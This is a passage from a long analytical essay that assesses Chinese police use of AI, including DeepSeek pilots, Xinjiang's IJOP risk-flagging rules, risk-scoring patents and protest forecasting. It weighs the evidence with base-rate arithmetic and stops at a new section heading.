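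Police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, wrote on the social media app WeChat that their DeepSeek platform could use video feeds and sensors to "analyse suspect trajectories and vehicle characteristics" and so help deploy officers. DeepSeek's R1 model handles only text. If Weiyuan uses R1, other software has to recognise the cars and faces first, and R1 can only work with the resulting descriptions and locations. Much of the advertised ability may therefore come from older parts of the system.

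These announcements are self-promotion by the adopters, and a police bureau can make one soon after installing a free model. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, describe police pilots that combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers on the spot. They conclude that most applications are still at the pilot stage and that police use DeepSeek mainly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. That is plausible, but they cite Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State* for it, which came out in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1.

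Some of the sharpest criticism comes from inside the police. Cheng and Ye (2024), of the public security bureau in Yueqing, Zhejiang province, write in *Challenges and Reflections on the Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology* that AI often serves only as a local showpiece, without an overall plan or deeper development. Ye works in the bureau's AI research office and is unlikely to be hostile to the technology. The paper predates the DeepSeek wave, which made such showpieces even easier to produce.

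In *Problems and Countermeasures for DeepSeek in Government Services*, Renmin Zhongke's research institute made a similar complaint about Chinese government services in general. It counted more than 100 government bodies that had adopted DeepSeek, and described an attitude of "you've got it, so I'll get it too". Some had spent heavily on the model and computing equipment without working out what they needed, and a few had exaggerated the results.

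### A dispatcher on paper

Chinese police academics have published more ambitious plans. *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (Lin, 2025) presents the model as a response to slow reactions and inefficient service. *Research on the Construction of an Intelligent Agent for Precise Matching* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for a DeepSeek system that decides which officers and equipment to send to an incident.

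Their system relies on a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the relationships between them. It would record each officer's skills, experience, past performance and current status, the location and condition of equipment, and the history of similar cases. DeepSeek would read the incoming report and identify the type of incident, its location and the level of threat. The software would then find available officers and equipment in the graph and score each combination:

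*F* = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*B* + *w*₃*C*

Here *A* stands for response time, *B* for how well the officer and equipment suit the incident, and *C* for workload. The weights *w* set how much each counts. Ma and colleagues do not give values for the weights or explain how to put minutes and skills on the same scale.

The choice of weights can decide who is sent. For example, if a man is threatening to jump from a roof, a nearby patrol officer might score 0.9 for speed, 0.3 for suitability and 0.5 for workload, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A trained negotiator further away might score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5. If speed, suitability and workload have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the negotiator ranks first, by 0.67 to 0.64. If the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the patrol officer ranks first, by 0.70 to 0.64, though a dispatcher might send both.

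Ma and colleagues conclude that the design significantly improves response speed and accuracy, but they report no test. One of them works for the Changzhou police, which suggests some practical interest. A student innovation programme funded the research. They acknowledge that biased data could distort the matches and that the system's decisions need to be easier to explain and trace for legal purposes.

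*Research and Application of a Public Security Intelligent Early-Warning System Based on Large Models* (Zhang and Cai, 2026) proposes combining database records with free text and analysing chains of events. Zhang works for Huawei and Cai for the Guangdong provincial police. They train the model to distinguish similar situations that carry different risks. The paper shows what Huawei and a provincial police department are exploring together, but not that officers receive the system's warnings.

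### iFlytek's emergency calls and 202 dialects

The speech recognition company iFlytek has a large public sector business. Ryan and colleagues report that 89 judicial bodies, including 28 courts, were using its Spark language model by October 2024. At the 2025 police technology conference that Vivian Wang attended, Fang Ce, the head of iFlytek's police department, said its software could log and analyse emergency calls. He said it could also infer when a caller was referring to a crime indirectly, which a keyword search would miss.

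Fang said that iFlytek's speech model recognised 74 foreign languages and 202 Chinese dialects, the dialects "for our national security". The company was also working "in limited ways" with police in ethnic minority areas, which Fang described as an effort to protect their languages. Human rights groups have long accused iFlytek of helping the state monitor minorities by their voices. The company says it protects users' privacy.

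These are sales claims, and Wang found it hard to tell how many of the products at the conference worked. A count of dialects does not measure how accurately the software transcribes each one. In some southern accents the Mandarin words for "four" and "ten" can sound alike, so a small transcription error could send a patrol to the wrong building. A language model that reads only the transcript could not check the audio to correct the error.

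Police work also helps iFlytek improve its products. Fang called police reports an especially valuable source of data because there are so many of them.

### Requests to American chatbots

OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, reported in 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to China whose users wanted help with surveillance projects. Some wanted to debug or promote software for monitoring social media. One wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of journeys by Uyghurs.

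Unlike the announcements and tenders, OpenAI's disclosures describe observed uses of a language model, though only for coding and paperwork. They do not show that anyone built the proposed system or that the monitoring software ran on OpenAI's models. The company also had to infer who the users were, and it sees only its own customers, so it would not detect a police bureau running DeepSeek on the bureau's own servers.

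### Why the officer's check may fail

Language models sometimes produce made-up information because they are trained to generate likely text, which can be false. Renmin Zhongke's institute warns that DeepSeek can give plausible but wrong answers to questions about government policy. A summary of a police case can contain subtler errors, such as changing "the witness thought he had a knife" to "he had a knife". Shanghai's case-handling tender calls for a link from each fact to its source, which makes such errors easier to find if someone checks the source.

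Time pressure makes prosecutors less likely to catch a language model's mistakes. In April 2025, Anhui province launched an AI system for prosecutors that reportedly cuts case review time by 50 to 70 per cent. Some of the saving may come from less typing and searching. But if it comes from reading the model's summary instead of the case file, prosecutors are skipping the check that would catch its mistakes.

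A second reader may not catch the software's errors either. In Shanghai's planned system, the software extracts key facts in theft, injury and dangerous driving cases and shows them to both the officer who requests a suspect's detention and the superior who approves it. If both rely on the extract, neither will notice what it got wrong.

Sha and colleagues found Chinese officers reluctant to use AI, which suggests they are not especially inclined to trust it. Pressure from above may matter more than trust. Ryan and colleagues describe two examples, neither of which involves police using language models. In Xinjiang, police had orders to follow an older data platform unquestioningly, even though it wrongly classified some people as high risk. In Shanghai, a prosecutor who wants to override a model's recommendation and drop a case has to explain why and send a form to a superior. Agreeing with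 the model takes less paperwork, which gives prosecutors a reason to agree in doubtful cases.

Language models also create new ways for data to leak. Running DeepSeek inside the police network keeps files away from outside companies, but a dishonest officer or contractor could ask it for a summary of someone's life instead of searching the records table by table. The stored questions and answers are also sensitive because they reveal whom police are investigating. Shanghai's case-handling tender includes access controls and protection against manipulated prompts. These precautions don't stop people from pasting their work into a public chatbot, which is how the users OpenAI banned shared Chinese surveillance plans with an American company.

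## Rating individuals as risks

Chinese police listed people for special attention long before they had software to score them. A police classification from the 2000s has seven types of key person: terrorism suspects, people considered a threat to stability, people involved with drugs, fugitives, people with serious criminal records, mentally ill people thought likely to cause harm, and persistent petitioners. Local lists can be broader. Techdirt's *The Future Of Policing In China Is Pervasive, Surveillance-Driven Law Enforcement*, which draws on New York Times reporting, also mentions migrant workers, "idle" teenagers, ethnic minorities and people with HIV.

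Police make these lists themselves and don't need a court's approval. Officers may visit a listed person regularly, question the neighbours or receive an alert whenever the person travels. DT Next's *'An invisible cage' Minority report*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation, describes software that can alert officers when a fraud victim sets out for Beijing to petition for repayment, or when someone with a history of mental illness gets near a school. Local officials want to stop petitioners from reaching the capital because a complaint there can embarrass them or expose wrongdoing. Police may intercept petitioners on the way, send them home or detain them.

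In these examples, officials have already chosen whom to watch, and the software shows them what that person is doing. But software can also produce new suspects. A rule can flag everyone who shares a hotel room with a key person, or everyone who stops using a smartphone, without anyone first adding their names to a list. Police in Xinjiang applied rules of this kind to a whole population.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

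The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collected data on Xinjiang's residents and flagged people for officials to investigate. It was built by China Electronics Technology Group, the state-owned military contractor that ultimately owns Hikvision. The best account of its rules is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), which examines a November 2017 version of the officials' mobile app. The German security company Cure53 reverse-engineered the app and reconstructed many of its screens. The researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officials but could not fully determine how the central system flagged people.

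The platform received data from cameras, checkpoints, visitor registers at housing estates and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also drew on records of electricity use, parcel deliveries and petrol purchases. Some checkpoints secretly read the identification codes of people's phones as people showed their identity cards. On home visits, officials used the app to record other details, such as height, blood type, religious status, bank account and car colour.

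The app had a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention. A few had an obvious link to violence, such as people who knew how to make explosives, although that type also included people who knew how to weld. Others covered unofficial imams, people with more children than the law allowed, and anyone who avoided the neighbours and rarely used the front door. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Skype.

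Much of the system seemed to work through simple if-then rules. If the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, for example, the platform sent an official to find out why. The official chose an explanation from a menu and recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation.

| What set off an alert | Explanations the app offered |
|---|---|
| A household used an unusual amount of electricity | New appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, no explanation |
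| A car's driver was not its owner | Borrowed, bought or sold, rented, hired |
| An identity card dropped out of the records | Work elsewhere, school, hospital, travel, detention, whereabouts unclear |
| A phone was registered to someone else | Lent to another person, account opened without permission |

Other rules in the app required officials to question people whose relatives had opened a new phone account, moved within the country or failed to return from abroad.

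Human Rights Watch concluded that the platform might be less sophisticated than officials advertised, though more complex analysis could have taken place on the central servers. James Mulvenon, a security analyst quoted by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, says the platform substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement, but there is little evidence for this in the app. Simple rules were enough to do great harm because officials could apply them to millions of people and act on the results.

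At checkpoints, the app could prompt officers to collect information from a flagged person, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Police had released one man, called Alim in the report, from detention as innocent. He could move around freely for a week, until he entered a shopping centre and an alarm went off. The police advised him to stay away from public places.

A good explanation did not necessarily help. Police found WhatsApp on the phone of a man who lived abroad and often travelled back to Xinjiang. He told them that new phones where he lived came with the app installed. They asked for a receipt, and his wife sent one. The authorities took him to a political education camp shortly afterwards.

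### Why officials detained people

Leaked police bulletins show that in one week of June 2017, the platform named 24,412 "suspicious" people in four parts of southern Xinjiang. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, detained 706 on criminal grounds and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. Officials could not yet reach another 5,508, some because officials could not find them. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication", but specialists who examined them for ICIJ judged them authentic.

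Two-thirds of the people flagged lost their freedom within days. This shows that officials acted on the platform's flags, not that the flags were accurate. Criminal detention is a somewhat better test of accuracy, and only 2.9 per cent of those flagged were criminally detained. Even that test is weak, because Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism very broadly.

Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10 per cent of them. Roughly four in five of this group were on the list because of a relative, and the others had downloaded or shared forbidden material. The list contains no allegation that anyone in this group committed, incited or planned violence. The platform had recorded, to the second, four calls that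 one woman, "Ms. T", received from a foreign number. Her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called that number.

A second list, from Karakax county, covers families with relatives who had gone abroad and not returned, so it is not a random sample of detainees. Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, found 484 people on it who had been in the camps and had a reason recorded for their detention. Officials had labelled 116 of them "untrustworthy", and for 98 of these the label referred to their decade of birth, such as "born in the 1980s or later". For 88 of the 116, "untrustworthy" was effectively the only reason. In one such case, officials recommended release because the person had no extreme religious ideas. Catholic News Agency's *Leak from Xinjiang shows some Uyghurs are detained for family size* reports that the most common reason on the list was breaking birth control rules, often alongside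 others.

Officials, as well as the platform, influenced these decisions. One official told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that local quotas had led his colleagues to arrest people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours, and to call them extremists. Better software would not have corrected this, because officials had to find a certain number of people whether or not that many were dangerous.

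This evidence mostly dates from 2016 to 2019. Officials later used the platform's data for other purposes, such as vetting applicants for police jobs and choosing "politically reliable" workers to send to factories elsewhere in China. According to a document from January 2020, the company that built the platform also won a Rmb281 million contract for a similarly named system in Yinchuan, capital of the Ningxia region. The contract was worth 28 times the largest budget in the Financial Times sample. Human Rights Watch could not establish how police used the Yinchuan system. It is also unclear what happened to the original platform after 2020. Kondi has documented recent AI purchases by Xinjiang's police, but they do not prove that police still use the old platform to choose whom to investigate.

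### The Chongqing and Guizhou patents

Two more recent designs, which China Media Project describes, would score people outside Xinjiang. Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing devised one for petitioners. Cameras and sound sensors in the rooms where petitioners meet officials would warn police of heightened emotion. A petitioner would also count as high risk because of certain "life observations":

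- more than three inflammatory social media posts in a month
- no steady job for over a year, or no social security
- homelessness
- a report of not going out for seven days or more

Exact thresholds make these rules look more scientific than they are. Someone has to decide which posts are inflammatory, and a post accusing an official of theft might be both angry and true. A petitioner may have lost a job because of the dispute behind the petition, or because pursuing it took years. Someone who stays home for a week may be in despair or may have the flu. Local authorities also sometimes confine petitioners to their homes during political meetings, so officials could themselves cause the behavior that the rules treat as a warning sign.

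If any one of these signs is enough to put a petitioner on the list, the list grows quickly as signs are added. With four independent signs, each true of 5 per cent of petitioners, 18.5 per cent would have at least one (1 − 0.95⁴). In practice the signs overlap, since homeless people are often unemployed, which would make the list shorter but concentrate it on the poorest.

Guizhou Normal University's design, from August 2025, would use one of OpenAI's GPT models as its "core reasoning tool" to predict "social governance incidents". The model would consider reports of a person's "personality traits", "long-term emotional states" and "degree of exposure to negative cultural influences", as well as criminal and drug records, serious mental illness and tense family relationships. China Media Project notes that the patent gives no method for collecting data on negative cultural influences, and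 that tension at home may come from living with an abusive parent or spouse.

A language model can turn such a description into a confidently worded paragraph and a risk level. But to learn which descriptions precede violence, it would need many past cases with known outcomes, including people with the same troubles who harmed nobody. Without those cases, its answer depends on common assumptions about dangerous people and on the report writer's wording. The New York Times found a similar weakness in files on petitioners, in which officials could enter labels such as "paranoid" or "short tempered". According to a procurement document described by Techdirt, the data would later be used to train machine-learning models. Such models could flag people because officials find them difficult, even if they are not dangerous.

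Neither patent proves that police use these scores, because universities can file patents for systems that nobody builds. The patents are evidence of what researchers at two public institutions considered worth proposing.

### Screening for misfortune after the 2024 attacks

After the attacks on crowds in autumn 2024, officials in several places began looking for people whose lives had gone wrong. One formula was "four withouts and five losses". The four withouts were no spouse, no children, no job or income, and no property. The losses included failed investments, disappointment in life, broken relationships and psychological imbalance, though the wording varied between places.

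The formula fits the Zhuhai driver and the Wuxi student quite well, but it also fits many other people. A typical 21-year-old student has no spouse, children, job or property, and so meets all four "withouts" even if nothing has gone wrong in their life.

This kind of screening does not require AI, since a grid worker (who watches an assigned block of homes) can ask about a divorce or hear about it from a neighbour. How officials respond to what they learn matters more than how they learn it. A mediator who helps settle a dispute over a flat may do some good even if the owner was never going to hurt anyone. But if the visit puts the owner on a police list, people may stop telling officials or counsellors about their troubles, and the screening will miss those who most need attention. No public figures show how many people officials listed after the attacks or how many of them received help.

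### What the Geedge documents show

Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship and monitoring systems, explored a more ambitious kind of profile. Its internal files leaked in September 2025. The leak totaled 572 gibibytes and included documents and source code, according to *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026). Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, examined the research teams' minutes and progress reports. The teams wanted language models to combine people's locations, social ties and browsing activity into profiles of "harmful" individuals, to help predict what they would do next and with whom.

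The staff wrote these files for each other, so the files are good evidence of what they intended, but not of a working product. The files run only to 2024, when the teams complained of a shortage of graphics processors and turned towards knowledge graphs. Benson and Goldstein say it is unclear what such systems can do now, and that their predictions may be weaker than the designers hoped. Secondhand accounts make stronger claims. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a newsletter from Human Rights in China, says Geedge is developing tools that profile people and estimate their "political risk" before they take any public action.

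Benson and Goldstein use the case to argue for stricter American controls on advanced chips. A shortage of processors could well slow language models that read a whole population's internet traffic. It would do much less to stop a system like Xinjiang's, because checking whether a driver owns a car takes almost no computing power.

### Finding 100 attackers among 10 million people

Even a very accurate risk score would mostly flag people who will never commit an attack, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 100 of a city's 10 million residents will commit an attack, and that a score flags 90 per cent of them and only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 future attackers and about 100,000 other people.

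| | Will attack | Will not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 |

The police get a list of 100,089 people, of whom about one in 1,100 is a future attacker. Visiting each person for half an hour a month would take about 600,000 hours a year, or 300 officers working 2,000 hours each. If the police could watch only 1,000 people and picked them at random from the list, they would on average choose fewer than one future attacker. For half the people on the list to be future attackers, the score could wrongly flag at most about one in 111,000 harmless residents.

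These assumptions favour the software. Nobody has shown that a score based on divorce, debt or angry posts identifies close to 90 per cent of attackers, and few cities have had anywhere near 100 attacks to train the software on.

Prediction is easier when the outcome is common. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 released prisoners will reoffend, and that a much cruder score correctly flags 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the others. That is 2,100 people from each group, so half of those flagged will reoffend. Success in forecasting ordinary reoffending is therefore weak evidence that police can find the next person to drive into a crowd.

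Results from the United States are discouraging even for gun violence, which is much more common than mass attacks. In 2013 Chicago's police tested a list of 426 people whom software rated as most at risk of involvement in gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to look for suspects in unsolved cases.

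### How police attention confirms a prediction

The Chicago arrests could make the list look accurate to anyone who judged it by arrests alone. The problem arises whenever police watch high-scoring people more closely and then use what they find to update the scores.

Two neighbours who behave identically can end up with different records in the software if police visit one every month because of a high score and the other once a year. If each visit has a 10 per cent chance of turning up something to record, such as an unregistered guest, the first neighbour has a 72 per cent chance of a new entry within a year (1 − 0.9¹²), compared with 10 per cent for the second.

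In Xinjiang, this circularity was part of the design. The 36 person types included people who had been through political education and people linked to someone under special watch. The platform also prompted officials to investigate identity cards that had dropped out of its records, and possible explanations included criminal detention and political education. The state could therefore detain a person and then receive an alert that the person was missing. A former detainee called Nur said his relatives' cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the authorities detained him.

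Zenz describes how village work teams entered details about households into the platform, which combined them with police data and flagged people, often for the same teams to investigate. A team's own suspicion could therefore come back to it as a computer alert that looked like independent confirmation.

Police could test for this by giving a random sample of people with low scores the same scrutiny as those with high scores and comparing what they found. They could also leave out anything that was found only because of an earlier flag. Chen Yongsheng (2024), of Peking University's law school, warns that errors and discrimination in predictive policing algorithms are hard to avoid or correct, and recommends audits of their accuracy and risks.

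An audit would also need honest records, which officials are less likely to keep when they are under pressure to answer every alert. The Xinjiang official who described the arrest quotas said he and his colleagues eventually had too many checks to do them properly. When the platform lost track of a villager, they would ask him, "You didn't go anywhere?" If he agreed, they wrote that he had been working in the fields and that everything was fine.

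## Forecasting protests and unrest

Olcott's boldest claim is that the upgraded network lets the state "predict potential unrest in real time". This could mean noticing a crowd as it forms, spotting a dispute that may grow, or forecasting that people will protest at a given place and time. Only the last two are predictions, and the public evidence that China can do either comes mostly from patents and other proposals.

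### Noticing a crowd as it forms

In December 2025 the Fujian Police Academy, which answers to the provincial government, released a method for detecting an abnormal build-up of people that could become a mass incident. According to China Media Project, sound sensors, cameras and official reports feed an AI system, which flags an incident as soon as it starts to develop. If the system misses one, it reviews the video and sound recordings to improve detection.

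Cameras can count people and measure how fast a crowd is growing, as existing crowd alerts do. Microphones can pick up chanting around a corner. An official report might record that a nearby factory has not paid its workers for three months.

Combining signals helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that a protest is forming in a square at one moment in 10,000, that a crowd alert is 50 times as likely during a protest as at other times, and that loud voices are 20 times as likely. If the signals were independent, both together would raise the chance of a protest to about one in 11. But a concert also produces a dense crowd and loud voices, so the microphone adds less than in this calculation. The report about wages may add more, because concerts don't make such reports more likely.

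As China Media Project describes it, the method corrects the software for missed incidents but not for false alarms. Software corrected only for misses tends to become more sensitive and flag more harmless crowds, so police would also have to give it data on which alarms were wrong. It can learn from a miss only if police hear about the incident some other way.

Many protests don't draw a dense crowd. In October 2026, nine construction workers in Shantou, Guangdong province, climbed onto the roof of an apartment block to demand unpaid wages, according to *中國「異見」遍地開花！美NGO統計* (吳, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. A crowd counter would not have flagged nine people, although an alert for someone at the edge of a roof might have detected them.

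Zhejiang Dahua's 2020 patent application, *Abnormal person gathering early warning method and system and related device*, now inactive, gives the example of victims of illegal fundraising gathering around the venue of a major event. The newer products may recognise such a gathering more reliably.

### Spotting a dispute that may grow

A dispute can leave records for months before anyone protests in the street. Residents complain to officials and post online, and grid workers upload reports in real time through an app.

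China Media Project describes several proposals for systems to detect or predict unrest. A research unit under the Jiangxi provincial government wants to predict incidents from what grid workers enter on portable "smart terminals". A March 2025 design from Sichuan University combines video, social media and sensor data to send grid workers real-time warnings. In January 2025, Fujian Jieyun Software, a private company, proposed a system that searches video and audio from the authorities for "negative sentiment words" and trends in disputes.

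On a housing estate, such a system could combine a grid worker's note about an argument over parking fees, four residents' complaints to the city about their property manager, and a dozen people's posts about the same company. A language model would turn each text into a record with a date, an address, a company and a topic. The software would then group the records that share an address and a company and compare their number with the usual level. If the estate normally produces two records a month and now has 17 in a week, the software would warn an official.

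Older designs needed more preparation than those using language models. *Mass disturbance warning method and system applied to short texts*, a Chinese patent, first builds a knowledge base of concepts, facts, events and rules from internet and communications data. A language model can recognise "they've pocketed our repair fund" as a complaint about property management without a rule for that phrase, but it may still count one resident three times if she phones the city, posts online and tells the grid worker.

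Most disputes never lead to a protest. *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count of protests published by the American democracy organisation Freedom House, cites government figures of 665,000 pay disputes filed with local labour offices in 2024. The monitor recorded 3,704 protests and other acts of dissent that year. Even if each had grown out of a different pay dispute, only one dispute in 180 would have led to one. The monitor misses many protests, but the true number would have to be far higher for a typical dispute to lead to one.

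A warning about a dispute need not lead to a police response. *Fengqiao-Style Policing* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes the Fengqiao experience, which Xi Jinping has revived, as a grassroots model of early conflict resolution, community participation and cost-effective governance. In its AI+ blueprint, the State Council likewise foresees people and AI working together on security. China Media Project suggests that AI may mainly entrench the Fengqiao ideas, which are six decades old.

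A mediator who hears early about a quarrel over parking fees may well settle it. A dispute over unpaid wages is harder to settle, because a mediator cannot make a bankrupt builder pay. Sometimes the local government is a party to the conflict. In a dispute over a land seizure, for example, the officials who receive the warning may be the ones who want the land. The monitor has recorded more than 1,100 protests over land seizures and forced relocation since June 2022, and 吳 links them to local governments' dependence on income from land.

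Officials also act on much broader forecasts that don't need AI. New directives aim to prevent large numbers of migrant workers from "idling in their hometowns", according to Freedom House's *The CCP is Trying—and Failing—to Extinguish Defiance among Chinese Citizens*. Wage protests rise before every Lunar New Year, when migrant workers want to be paid before they go home. A police chief in Guangdong can safely predict some protests in January, but predicting which building sites they will happen at is much harder.

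### Forecasting a protest at a given time and place

In June 2025 Zhejiang Provincial Post & Telecom, a company majority-owned by China Telecom, proposed using mobile phone positions to predict residents' behaviour and forecast social risks. Phone positions could show 300 people from several villages converging on a government office, but only once they were on their way. Days earlier, the same data might show that some of them had started meeting every week, but an ordinary group such as a new choir would produce the same pattern.

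The best measured results come from outside China. EMBERS, an American system, began forecasting protests in ten Latin American countries in November 2012. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) explains that the system uses sources such as tweets, news, blogs and Facebook event pages, and sends about 40 warnings a day. Each warning gives a date, a place, a reason, the kind of people expected to protest and a probability. MITRE, an independent evaluator, compared the warnings with newspaper reports. In one month's results, 69 per cent of warnings matched a protest, and 82 per cent of protests had a matching warning. On average, the warnings came 8.9 days before the newspaper reports.

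A match could be fairly loose, however. The basic rules required the protest to be in the same country and within seven days of the predicted date, and a stricter version also required it to be within 300 kilometres. EMBERS measured the accuracy of the date separately:

date score = 1 − min(days off, 7) / 7

A warning that was six days off scored only 0.14 for its date but could still count as a match. Most matches were probably better than that, since the average quality score, which also covered place, reason and participants, was 3.11 out of 4. *EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) also cautions against confusing lead time with accuracy. The 8.9-day lead time runs to the newspaper report, which may appear after the protest.

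During large upheavals, such as Brazil's protests in June 2013, EMBERS clearly beat a simple forecast based on the previous three months. In ordinary months the simple forecast did about as well. EMBERS got some of its warnings from people who announced their plans. One of its five models searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" near a mention of a future date, and ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. Chinese organisers can seldom advertise so openly. Chinese police may be able to read private messages and phone records that EMBERS never had, but they have not published a comparable test.

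More recent research shows how much forecasts depend on records of past unrest. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti, 2026) used six years of news headlines and seasonal patterns to forecast whether protesters would block any of six main roads in Bolivia. For the next day, the paper's preferred model had an AUC of 0.677 (guessing scores 0.5), while a standard statistical model that used only the dates of past roadblocks scored 0.704. At seven days, the scores fell to 0.578 and 0.606. The preferred model gave more reliable probabilities, but the headlines alone did little or no better than guessing.

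| Next-day forecast in Bolivia | Roadblock days caught | Warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model, low threshold | 78% | 51% |
| Preferred model, high threshold | 20% | 66% |
| Warn every day | 100% | About 40% |

Protesters blocked at least one of the roads on roughly 40 per cent of days, so even warning every day would often have been right. The researchers also chose the low threshold after seeing that it worked best on the test days.

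Forecasting protests in a single Chinese county would be much harder because they are rarer there. Freedom House recorded 5,343 acts of dissent in China in 2025, about two for each of the country's roughly 2,800 county-level units. At the low threshold, the Bolivian model gave warnings on about half the days without a roadblock. If a county's police had a model with the same error rates, fewer than 1 per cent of its warnings would be followed by a recorded protest the next day. If protests were ten times as common as recorded, the share would rise to about 8 per cent.

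Forecasts improve once unrest has begun. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) found that models could predict the next day's protest activity during the 2024 uprising, and that recent visible state violence was the most useful signal. Such forecasts could help police already facing an uprising decide where to send officers the next day.

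General-purpose language models are another option, and Guizhou Normal University has proposed using one to predict incidents. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) tested GPT-4 on monthly conflict forecasts and found mostly low precision and recall. Much stronger models have come out since, but they still have no direct evidence of a plan if nobody has written it down.

### Sudden protests in 2022, 2025 and 2026

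Chinese police had predictive software before the protests of November 2022. *An Invisible Cage*, published that June, described a system in Tianjin for stopping petitioners from travelling to Beijing. In October, Peng Lifa hung banners criticising Xi from a bridge in Beijing. Civicus Monitor reports that he later received a nine-year sentence. A lone protester would not register as a crowd, but a camera that responds to written descriptions might now detect him if someone had described the scene in advance.

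On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed pandemic barriers for delaying the rescue. People protested there the next day, and by the weekend crowds had gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, some holding blank sheets of paper. Police did not prevent the gatherings. Afterwards they questioned many participants, including some who had covered their faces, and protesters suspected that police had used phone location data to identify them.

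Text search would have helped police more than the other new tools, but only in tracing people afterwards. Crowd alerts would have added little in Shanghai, where officers were already watching the vigil grow. A system that looked for grievances would have found anger about lockdowns almost everywhere, which would not have helped police decide which street to guard. After the protest in Ürümqi, a good forecasting model might have predicted more protests elsewhere and given police in Shanghai about a day to prepare.

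The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2026) says the party does not tolerate protests that challenge its leadership. These protests matter most to the leadership but are much rarer than wage protests, so a model has fewer examples to learn from.

Some recent protests began with events that few people would have considered political risks. Freedom House has counted at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to an individual, or in one case to animals, brought hundreds of people onto the streets. In August 2025, a video of a girl being bullied led hundreds of people to protest at the government building in Jiangyou, Sichuan province. Police cracked down, and thousands gathered that evening. In June 2026, people in Chongqing protested outside the home of a man accused of killing cats and dogs. Police detained some of them on the first day, which drew more residents, and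 the protest lasted until a crackdown on the fourth morning.

Freedom House concludes that early suppression made both protests larger. An early alert might therefore do harm if it only brings the police sooner. Software could have helped prevent a protest in Jiangyou only if it had picked out one bullying case from many and officials had then handled that case in a way that satisfied the public.

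### Protest counts in 2025 and 2026

Freedom House collects cases of dissent from news reports, civil society organisations and Chinese social media. It counted 44 per cent more cases in 2025 than in 2024, but its totals for 2026 are much lower.

| Quarter | Recorded acts of dissent | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,392 | +45% |
| October–December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% |
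| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% |
| July–September 2026 | 948 | −33% |

Censorship is a more likely explanation for the fall in recorded protests than the police upgrade. On 12 February 2026 China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half from March to June compared with the year before the campaign. A drop that large could account for most or all of the fall in recorded protests. Even before the campaign, two-thirds of the 2,970 protest posts that researchers collected from June to December 2025 had disappeared by January.

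Counting protests is also risky. The citizen journalist Xiao Wu went missing in September 2026, and Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026) cites reports that police in Guangzhou had detained him over a review of labour incidents in 2025.

### Why a forecast is hard to check

Police cannot tell a prevented protest from a false alarm, and two imaginary districts show how badly this can mislead them:

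| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that police acted on | 100 | 100 |
| Protests that would have happened without police action | 50 | 5 |
| Protests that police prevented | 45 | 0 |
| Protests that took place | 5 | 5 |
| Warnings with no protest afterwards | 95 | 95 |

District A's software is useful and District B's is nearly always wrong, but their records look identical. Both police chiefs could claim to have prevented 95 protests.

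EMBERS avoided this problem because its warnings went to evaluators rather than to police who might break up the protests. Chinese police could avoid it by sealing some forecasts until the date had passed, or by choosing at random which warnings to act on. But if an officer ignored a warning as part of an experiment and the protest took place, the officer would have difficulty justifying the decision to a superior.

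Checking sealed forecasts would still require an honest record of what happened. Local officials can get into trouble for a protest, so they have reasons to record it as a private quarrel or leave it out. A model trained on their files may predict where officials report protests rather than where protests happen, and testing it against the same files would not reveal the mistake.

Protesters also adapt. Text filters could not detect a message on a blank sheet of paper, and people who know that police track phones can leave theirs at home. Software can adapt by expanding its search terms. EMBERS started with words such as "protest" and "march", then added others that often appeared with them. This works only while people discuss their plans where the software can read them, and heavy censorship pushes people to discuss them elsewhere.

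## What is known about the effects

Surveillance could reduce protests even if police never predict one correctly, because people may stay home if they expect cameras to identify them. Researchers have measured this kind of effect in China, along with effects on political detentions, crime and public opinion. But the data in the main studies end in 2020 or earlier, so they cover the older street cameras, face recognition and police databases. Most published results for the newer systems come from officials and manufacturers.

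### Face recognition and unrest

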